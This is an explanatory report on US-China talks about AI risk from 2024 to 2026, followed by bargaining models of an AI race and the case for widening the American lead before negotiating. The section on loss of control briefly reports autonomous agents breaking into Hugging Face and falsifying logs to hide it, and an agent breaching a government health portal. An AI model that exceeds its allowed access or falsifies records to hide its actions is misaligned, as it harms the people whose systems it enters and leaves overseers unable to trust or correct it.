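# When an AI Deal Between the United States and China Becomes Feasible, and What Would Signal It

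## What kinds of deal are possible and how far the talks have got

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have discussed its dangers on and off since 2024. The talks have produced a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and two understandings that humans should stay in charge of weapons, but no binding deal, meaning an agreement that limits what each government or its companies may do with AI. Analysts disagree about what would make such a deal feasible. Some think the United States must first pull far ahead, some that both governments must first fear a catastrophe, and some that the two sides need something of similar value to trade. Others think Washington should keep its lead and sign nothing.

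### Why these two governments matter most

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. US companies released 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies released 30, according to a Stanford University count quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that China was second to the United States and suggested that nobody else was close (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). A limit that both governments accept therefore covers most of the frontier, but if only one accepts it, the other can carry on and overtake.

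Training and running these systems takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and Washington restricts who may buy them. It does this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or remote access to them to another country. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. The US Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. Fudan University notes that rules from January 2026 require the licensed chips to pass through the United States for testing, which has made the Chinese side worry about tampering and hidden access. Chinese officials have complained about American restrictions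 since the first round of AI talks, so any large agreement would probably have to address export controls, even if only by explicitly leaving them out.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them. Smaller episodes of this kind happened in 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The agents ran on models from the US company OpenAI. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported both cases. Neither involved China, but in the Australian case a US company's system got into another country's government network.

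Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued for it in September 2026. He thought it would require cooperation between the United States and China, but also that China must not become the dominant AI power. Neither government liked the idea at first. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called the existential fears behind it a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States.

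### A scale of agreements

The word "deal" covers undertakings that differ enormously in what they cost. The table arranges them from the least constraining to the most.

| Kind of agreement | What the two governments undertake | What each gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To meet and compare views on risk | Officials' time and a little candour |
| Incident channel | To tell each other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm | Secrecy about its own accidents |
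| Statement of principle | To declare that neither will use AI in a certain way | An option, though only on paper if nobody can check |
| Shared testing | To exchange methods or results of safety tests, or to run the tests together | Some secrecy about what its best models can do |
| Limits on capability or compute | To keep models below an agreed level of ability, or training runs below an agreed size | The freedom to build the strongest system it can, and some freedom from inspection |
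| Halt | To stop developing more capable systems | For the leader, a longer lead; for the follower, the chance to catch up |

The table's order is rough, since a compute limit set far above anything either side plans to build would demand less than an honest exchange of test results. Still, deals further down the table require a government to have more control over its own industry. A dialogue needs only diplomats, but to keep a limit or a halt, a government must be able to stop its own companies and let the rival see that it has done so. Limits and halts are binding deals. Shared testing also becomes binding if a government promises to hold back a model that fails, but exchanging methods alone does not restrict either side.

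The telephone line is the easy part of setting up an incident channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff for this. The threshold is hard to set. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to concentrate on cases that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. Triolo gives a much milder example of a trigger, an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. The Hugging Face break-in might have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives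 earlier warning, but it also regularly reveals to each government what its rival's best systems can do, and Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information.

Shared testing raises the same difficulty more acutely. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favours exchanging methods for evaluating models and for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. She adds that China would not accept a passive role in compliance frameworks that Washington alone defines, according to aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable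 systems. They would exclude access to US models, export controls and policy on open-source models. The version of shared testing that both might accept is therefore limited to each side testing its own models and telling the other how it does so.

Few people close to the talks ask for more than this. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work on testing, joint exercises, common terms and incident reports. The demand for a halt comes from people further from the talks. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress in November 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She was asking for an American law and did not mention a deal with China in that appeal.

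### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Five meetings make up the record so far. None has gone beyond a statement of principle, and none limits what either country may develop.

The first talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They came out of a meeting between President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the previous November, according to the Star Tribune's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Despite months of preparation, the envoys left without concrete decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, as China-US Focus (2024) noted. Each government published its own summary, and SecurityWeek reported on both. The summaries were polite, but they showed that American officials had raised China's "misuse of AI", while Chinese officials had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" that limited China's access to the technology.

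On the scale, this was only a dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as a meeting for "setting up the table", which seems fair for a first session. MacCarthy and Schonander are more critical, writing that the Geneva meeting stalled and concluding that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

A more definite result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle covers only that decision. It does not forbid either military to use AI for early warning or for sorting the information that reaches a president, and it does not limit how capable a model a company may train.

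Chinese scholars have since suggested ways to build on it. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic. He proposes that the two governments instead agree on specific red lines and procedures for assessing risk, and that Britain, France and Russia join them. Nobody has officially taken up these ideas. After Trump returned to office in early 2025, the second round of the Geneva dialogue never made it onto the agenda, Fudan University reports, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for the rest of that year.

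### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments described what they had agreed on AI differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 19 May that the leaders had had constructive exchanges and had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. He gave no agenda or date for it.

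Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the main American voice on these talks, described something larger. He told CNBC that the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He ranked the coming talks among the three most important achievements of the visit. He also said the United States could hold the talks because it was in the lead, and that it would build American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". Trump was vaguer, saying the leaders had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".

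A working protocol of the kind Bessent described would rank well above a dialogue. To keep powerful models from criminals, a government has to tell its companies how to guard them and perhaps which ones not to publish. Such rules could be a heavy burden for China, whose companies release many strong models for anyone to download. Cai warned during the same week that AI security should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models. So the one concrete aim that Washington announced in May meets a Chinese objection as soon as anyone tries to draft the terms, which may be why Guo's statement left it out.

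Guo spoke of an agreement to hold talks and mentioned no signature or text. His statement does not support later reports by some news aggregators that the two countries had signed an AI "pact" in Beijing. Ten days after the visit, Fudan University found that neither side had fully disclosed the arrangements or the agenda.

The talks started later than Bessent had predicted. In mid-May he said they could begin within four to eight weeks, which meant early July at the latest, but on 14 July MacCarthy and Schonander were still calling the dialogue "proposed". Economic officials met in New York shortly before the next summit and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

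### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first published texts on the talks from both governments since Trump's return. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also says the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

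The Chinese text matches the American one almost clause by clause, and the differences don't change what either side has to do. The Chinese text uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI". It puts the next exchange "in" November, while the American text allows for an earlier date. It also says the two countries agreed to establish the dialogue, while the American text says they "established" it. ChinaTechNews.com prints the two texts together, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) follows the Chinese wording.

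The White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump posted that Xi seemed to like it. When asked, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The term itself matters little, but the ministry's failure to confirm the agreement is a reason to be careful with more important agreements that only one government has described.

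The main results of the Washington visit were a dialogue and a promise of an incident channel. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House set no starting date and left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Triolo thought the governments would have to settle these points first. Bessent's protocol against non-state actors does not appear in the AI passage of either text, although Xi spoke during the visit of guarding together against malicious use. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

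Nobody in Washington that week proposed slowing development. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi did not say that himself. At the White House he said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with limits but does not commit him to any. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, judged that these results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

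### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of that year's APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about AI in war: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke of "no major military operation" without a human being.

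These formulas differ in scope. The first covers every military decision, down to a drone's choice of target, while the other two apply only to large operations and leave the word "major" undefined. Under the broad reading, both armed forces would have to give up weapons that pick their own targets. The narrow reading might require nothing new, since it is hard to imagine either government letting a machine decide to start a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub told VOA that unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also noted that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

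American plans are also mixed. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in such systems, but neither had passed when Frudd wrote in late November.

On the scale, the Shenzhen understanding is a statement of principle. It is broader than the Lima principle because it goes beyond nuclear weapons, but it is less well established. Both presidents affirmed the Lima principle, whereas VOA reports that no written statement after the Shenzhen talks mentioned the agreement there. The public knows of it mainly through one minister's television interview, which is thin evidence of how Beijing understands it, given the September episode over the name. Bessent himself separated the understanding from the contest over development,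 saying that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead" in that contest.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a financial news aggregator, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at the same meeting, but no official text is known to contain the phrase. The closest is Trump's claim, at a press conference on 20 November, that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told a Fox News correspondent that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though not if the regulations destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The White House did not answer a request from The Epoch Times for more detail. A wish to work on regulations gives the dialogue a topic, but it doesn't restrict anyone until the two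 governments name a rule.

The outcome of the two September promises is also unclear. The Korea Times understood the November exchange to be the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, while the experts who spoke to VOA expected a round of talks during or around the summit, at which officials might compare recent incidents and safety practices. By late November, no account of such talks had appeared, and neither government had announced that the incident channel was open.

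Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their countries' trade truce expires soon after, on 10 January 2027, and may well leave no time for other subjects. If AI does come up, publishing the Shenzhen understanding in English and Chinese, with the word "major" defined, would be a modest advance.

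## When two rivals each prefer a deal to a race

People who disagree about how to get an AI deal mostly rely on the same theory of bargaining, which political scientists developed to explain wars. It starts from the fact that both sides lose something in a contest, so some agreement should leave both better off than competing would. It is harder to explain why rivals so often fail to reach one.

### Why a costly contest leaves room for a bargain

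Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated the argument with a sum of money. Two players have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole amount at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning. On average a fight is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20), so neither should accept less than that. But any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting. The room for a bargain comes from the $40 that fighting would waste.

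Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. A will accept any share above p − cA, and B will accept any split that gives A less than p + cB. The range is therefore cA + cB wide. A stronger side gets better terms, but the width of the range doesn't depend on p.

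The result depends on three assumptions: the prize is divisible, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and both know that there is one true probability of winning, even if they estimate it differently. Their estimates can differ enough to rule out a deal. If both players in the example feel certain of winning, each expects a fight to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. This is an extreme case of mutual optimism, which means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%. Milder optimism narrows the range of splits both would accept but can still leave room for a deal. If each player puts their own chances at 65%, each wants at least $45, and $100 is enough to give both that much.

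Like a war, an AI race is expensive and its outcome is uncertain, and the rivals could avoid the expense by agreeing on an outcome in advance. The race may also end in a catastrophe for both sides, which gives them another reason to settle. The bargaining range for AI is the set of agreements that both governments prefer to continuing the race.

### A small model of the race

The model below adapts Fearon's to this case. Its numbers are illustrations and don't estimate anything. Winning the race is worth 1 to either side. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. If the two sides race, a catastrophe happens with probability r, and each side also pays a cost c. The leader thinks that it will win with probability pL if no catastrophe happens, and the follower puts its own chance at pF. Racing is therefore worth (1 − r)pL − c to the leader and (1 − r)pF − c to the follower. A deal still leaves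 a small risk of catastrophe, q, and the two sides divide the remaining value, 1 − q. A bargaining range exists when that value is enough to give each side at least what it expects from racing:

(1 − r)(pL + pF) − 2c ≤ 1 − q

Let c and q both be 0.02, so that a deal has 0.98 to share out. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 80% and the follower puts its own at 40%, so that their estimates add up to 120%. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the leader will want at least 0.74 and the follower at least 0.36. Together they want 1.10, which is more than the 0.98 available, so no deal can satisfy both. A range of acceptable deals exists only once the risk reaches 15%. If the follower accepts that its chance is 20%, a range exists even at a risk of 5%.

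| Leader's estimate | Follower's estimate | Risk both see in racing | Leader's minimum | Follower's minimum | Left over from 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.36 | Nothing: 0.12 short |
| 80% | 40% | 15% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0: a range just opens |
| 80% | 40% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.8825 | 0.0275 | 0.07 |

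A deal needs either agreement about who would win or a shared risk large enough to outweigh the disagreement. If the two countries' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 110%, a shared risk of about 7% is enough to create a range of deals that both prefer to a race. At 130%, the shared risk has to be about 22%, and at 150%, it has to be 32%.

The last three rows of the table all leave 0.07 to share, although the balance of power in them ranges from near-total dominance to equality. A deal is as feasible when the rivals agree that they are equal as when they agree that one dominates, because strength affects the condition only through what the two sides believe. The terms still differ greatly, and a follower that accepts it has a 5% chance of winning can expect very little from the deal.

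A lead makes a deal harder to reach if the other side doesn't recognize it. Suppose the United States makes a breakthrough and raises its estimate of its chance of winning from 80% to 90%, while Beijing doesn't know about the breakthrough, or discounts it, and stays at 40%. The two estimates then add up to 130%, and the shared risk needed for a deal rises from 15% to about 22%. If the breakthrough had convinced Beijing to lower its estimate to 10%, the disagreement would have disappeared.

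### Why both sides can stay too optimistic

Chris McGuire's view of the September talks nearly describes mutual optimism, since he thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement needs an explanation. Either one side knows something the other doesn't, or the question is too hard for them and they reason differently from the same facts.

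Both explanations probably apply to AI. Companies keep their best unreleased models to themselves, and governments hide how their armed forces and intelligence services use such systems. But people with the same public evidence also disagree about how much a chip shortage will hold China back. Sharing secrets would help with hidden information but might do little to settle disagreements about public evidence.

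Sharing secrets is also hard for rivals. Each side wants to avoid the contest but also wants good terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength. It may have just as good a reason to hide its strength if revealing it would help the other side prepare. Fearon's main example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply told them so, and explaining the war plan convincingly would have spoiled it. A government with a surprisingly good AI system would face the same problem. It could prove its claim by showing what the system does, but the rival might then copy the method or repair the weakness the system exploits.

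Talk alone does little to solve this. In Fearon's formal model, a statement that carries no penalty for the state making it does not change the risk of war, because a weakly committed state would say the same thing as a determined one. A costly signal, meaning an action a government would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing, can reveal its intentions. But Fearon warns that the most convincing signals in a crisis often create a real danger of war.

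Fearon also observes that leaders often conclude from an adversary's firmness that it is more willing to fight than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which they concluded that they were less likely to win. If leaders treat AI in the same way, Beijing would learn something about Washington's determination from a tough American position but very little about American models, so hard bargaining would do little to settle who is ahead.

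Two rivals that fully agree on the odds may still fail to reach a deal, because each may misjudge how much the other fears the race. Suppose both put the follower's chance of winning at 20%. A follower that sees a 30% risk of catastrophe would accept as little as 0.12, but one that sees a 5% risk would insist on at least 0.17. If the leader guesses that the follower sees the higher risk and offers 0.14, a follower that sees the lower risk will refuse, even though a different offer would have suited both.

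### When only one side is afraid

So far both sides have seen the same risk, but one government may be worried and fail to persuade its rival. In the first row of the table, the leader puts its chance of winning at 80% and the follower puts its own at 40%. If the follower thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a range of deals acceptable to both opens once the leader puts that risk at 20%. If the leader is the one who thinks the risk is 5%, the follower's estimate has to reach 35%. The leader's estimate matters more because it expects to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe.

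One-sided fear can therefore make a deal possible, but on worse terms for the frightened side. If the leader puts the risk at 30% and the follower still puts it at 5%, the leader's minimum falls from 0.74 to 0.54, while the follower's stays at 0.36. The leader can then get between 0.54 and 0.62, which is less than it would have demanded when it was calm. If the follower also came to put the risk at 30%, its minimum would drop to 0.26 and the leader could get as much as 0.72.

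Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes the same weakness in words. If a ruthless state thinks its partner has little choice but to cooperate, it can threaten to walk away unless it gets more. The threat is stronger when cooperation brings great benefits or a breakdown brings great dangers. Jervis gives the example of Charles de Gaulle, who extracted concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market.

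This gives a worried government a reason to convince its rival of the danger, and gives the rival a reason to suspect a trick. Trump and Chinese leaders both reacted with suspicion to Dario Amodei's call for pacing. They may have been wrong about his motive, but suspicion is roughly what one should expect when a warning is easy to give and would benefit the side giving it if the listener believed it.

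### How the race changes the danger

The risk of catastrophe is fixed in the small model, but a race can raise it by tempting competitors to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning only by lowering its safety level, which makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

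Two features of the contest set how strong the temptation is. A high μ means that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe success. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is also the assumption behind giving both losing and catastrophe a value of 0 in the small model above. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of safety levels that no team can improve on for itself by changing its own level alone. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

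| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages follow from very simple assumptions and are not forecasts about real companies, so the direction of the effects is more interesting than their size. Less enmity reduces the danger in all three columns, and it would also help in the bargaining model. If each side valued the other's safe victory half as much as its own, estimates of 80% and 40% would allow a deal at a shared risk of just under 6%, instead of 15%.

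The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing everyone's capability can be more dangerous than knowing only one's own, because the leading team then adjusts its safety to the size of its lead. A team that is far ahead can take every precaution, but one that is barely ahead drops nearly all of them to keep the runner-up from overtaking it.

Fearon's argument seems to imply the opposite, since he holds that shared information reveals the bargains both sides would prefer. But the teams in the race model can't bargain in equilibrium, so they can use information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that trust and joint projects might let competitors agree to leave the equilibrium. Knowing who is ahead therefore looks useful to governments that are negotiating and possibly harmful to those that are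 only racing.

Their result also qualifies the claim that agreed parity and agreed dominance serve equally well, which was true when the risk was held at 5%. If a close race leads both sides to neglect safety and the risk rises to 30%, racing is worth only 0.33 to each of two equal rivals, and a deal creates an extra 0.32 for them to share. If an overwhelming lead lets the leader take full care and the risk falls to 2%, the same as under a deal, the extra is only 0.04, which is what the two sides save by not racing. Parity therefore makes a deal more valuable by making the race more dangerous. A dominant leader may easily agree with its rival about the odds but still have little reason to sign.

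### The security dilemma

A deal can be better than a race for both sides and still fail, because each fears being the only one to keep it. Part of this problem is what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A government may build a powerful AI system purely to protect its networks, but its rival will see a system that could break into other people's. Even if neither government wants domination, the rival builds its own system in response, which seems to confirm the first government's fear.

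Jervis compares the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, while a hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal and ruins the hunt for the others. Each hunter likes cooperation best and leaves only if he doubts the others will stay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to break the agreement while the other keeps it, so mutual trust is not enough to sustain cooperation.

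Whether an AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how dangerous each side thinks it would be to race alone. Suppose two equal rivals split a deal worth 0.98, so each gets 0.49. If one could race in secret to certain victory, it would gain by doing so unless it thought its own project carried at least a 49% risk of catastrophe. Below that level, the rivals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the deal needs something besides fear of catastrophe to hold, such as a good chance of detecting cheating. A shared risk of 5% or 15% may make a deal worth signing, but it is far too low to deter cheating by itself.

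Even a small head start, far short of certain victory, can do almost as much to prevent a deal. Fearon compares two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In the small model, suppose two rivals agree that their chances are even, but whoever breaks the deal first raises its chance to 60%. Each would then need 0.55 to stay in the deal, which adds up to 1.10 and leaves no range of terms that both would accept. Although they agree on everything, they would be as far apart as the rivals in the first row of the table.

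Jervis thinks that fear of being cheated is the main cause of the dilemma, and that states cooperate more easily when they could survive being cheated. A state that would lose little if its rival cheated can wait for clearer evidence instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign. He also recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats, and using inspections to give each side some warning. The ideal partner could easily survive being cheated but would suffer badly in the long run if cooperation broke down.

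Jervis also asks whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether the weapons used for attack look different from those used for defence. The worst case is when attack is easier and nobody can tell the two apart, because a state that only wants protection then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor. Jervis saw something close to this in Europe before 1914. With frontier AI, attack and defence are clearly hard to tell apart, since a model that finds software flaws for its owner to repair can also find flaws to exploit. It is much less clear whether frontier AI makes attack easier overall.

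Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reveal its motives through its conduct without endangering itself only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence is far superior, even an aggressive state will build defences, so a peaceful one has to make large concessions to prove its intentions. AI doesn't seem to meet Montgomery's conditions, which makes it hard for a government to find small, safe ways to reassure a rival.

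### What a bargaining range leaves unsolved

The model covers only one period, but power shifts over time. Suppose two rivals agree that their chances of winning a race are even today, but that one of them will have a 90% chance next year. At a risk of 5%, both sides would prefer some deals to racing today, and the declining side would accept any share above 0.455. But next year the growing side can threaten to race again. Racing will then be worth 0.835 to it, which leaves at most 0.145 for the declining side. The declining side can foresee this, so it does better to race now, while its chances are even, unless it can take most of its share at once.

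Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and he thinks it explains preventive war better than fear of a later attack does. The declining state fights because it dislikes the peace that it would have to accept once its rival had grown. Neither side needs to be greedy or to misunderstand the other. He also shows how strong the motive can be. Let p1 be the rising side's chance of winning now and p2 its chance later, let δ be how much the states value next year relative to this one, and let cB be the declining side's cost of war. The declining side attacks when

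δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

With a shift from 50% to 90% and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the declining side attacks unless its losses from war would exceed 31 times the prize's value in a single year. States that care about the future are very hard to deter with the prospect of those losses alone.

Either the United States or China could be the side whose power is growing. An American lead might compound if AI systems speed up the research behind their successors, or China might close the gap once it makes better chips of its own. In either case, the growing side can't credibly promise restraint later. Fearon's solution is for that side to limit or hand over some of the sources of its future strength, as European powers once gave one another compensating territory. In an AI deal, compute would be the obvious thing to limit, though the growing side would give up a real advantage in return for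 a promise from its rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's ideas to AI, finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before advanced AI arrives and puts the most weight on commitment problems.

It's also unclear how two countries would divide the prize. In the small model, they can split 0.98 into any two shares, but if the first superintelligent system gave its owner lasting control over everyone else, the prize might be impossible to share. Fearon doubts that many prizes are indivisible. Rivals can add payments or concessions on other subjects, which for the United States and China might include tariffs or access to chips, and in principle they can draw lots. Powell (2006) treats indivisible prizes as commitment problems, because the loser of a lottery would have no reason to honour the result. If that is right, finding a way to guarantee the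 weaker side's share of AI's benefits will help more than finding a way to divide them.

Racing also brings in money, which war usually doesn't. The model subtracts 0.02 from each side's payoff for racing, but AI companies expect large profits, and a strict limit would reduce them. Suppose racing earns each side 0.05 more than a deal would. Two rivals who fully agree about the odds would then need to see a 12% risk of catastrophe before a range of acceptable deals opened. Under the original numbers, a range existed even if they saw no risk. Trump's condition that AI regulations must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" suggests that he sees the choice somewhat like this. Keeping a deal has drawbacks too. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists the costs of peace among the reasons why rational states fight. If inspections and lost secrecy lowered each side's payoff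 by 0.035, they would use up the whole 0.07 that agreement about the odds had created.

Finally, governments are not single actors. Fearon deliberately sets this aside, though he thinks it very important in practice that leaders may benefit from a war while others bear the losses. An AI company's executives would gain far more from winning than ordinary citizens would, and they would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe. A deal could therefore be good for both countries but look bad to the people whose cooperation it needs. Jervis adds that leaders can't bind their successors to an arrangement, however sincerely they support it themselves. An American president who promised ten years of restraint would be relying on later presidents to keep most of that promise.

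## The case for building a decisive lead before negotiating

If a deal depends on the two sides agreeing about who would win, the United States could try to pull so far ahead that Beijing stops expecting to catch up. Several American analysts recommend roughly this. They want limits on AI eventually, but think negotiations over them will fail until the capability gap (the number of months by which China's best models trail America's) is much wider.

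### McGuire's argument

Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI under Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia, makes the fullest version of this case. His article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, names two obstacles: China believes it has a chance of catching up, and it does not fear US reprisal if it breaks an agreement. He thinks no effective agreement on AI safety is possible while both obstacles remain. He does not make clear whether removing one would be enough, but he expects a larger lead to remove both.

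McGuire infers Beijing's motives mostly from its past conduct. He says that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts to describe shared dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also cites Chinese military strategists who call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The Lima principle on nuclear weapons doesn't reassure him, because he thinks there is no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. The Shenzhen understanding might be a counterexample, but only if it is read broadly.

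He sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope it then keeps an agreement. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to shock Chinese leaders into putting safety first. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", tightening export controls to widen the American lead as far as possible.

McGuire chooses maximum pressure partly because the alternatives could fail badly. If Washington gave up chips and Beijing then cheated, the United States would have lost its lead and gained nothing, and waiting for a crisis means relying on a disaster. The best point in his favour, at least from an American perspective, is that the United States still ends up further ahead if maximum pressure fails to produce a deal. McGuire wants that lead anyway, because he thinks Chinese cyberattacks and intelligence operations that use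 AI may soon be the largest threat to American security.

The pressure would mainly involve closing loopholes. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American tools. McGuire claims that much tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He also says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make American models four times as capable as Chinese ones, an 18-month lead about 23 times, and a 24-month lead 64 times. These multiples are loose because he doesn't define capability, but they show why he calls such a lead "an eternity". His forecast of a wider lead rests on China's dependence on American chips, and he doesn't explain how he converted that dependence into months.

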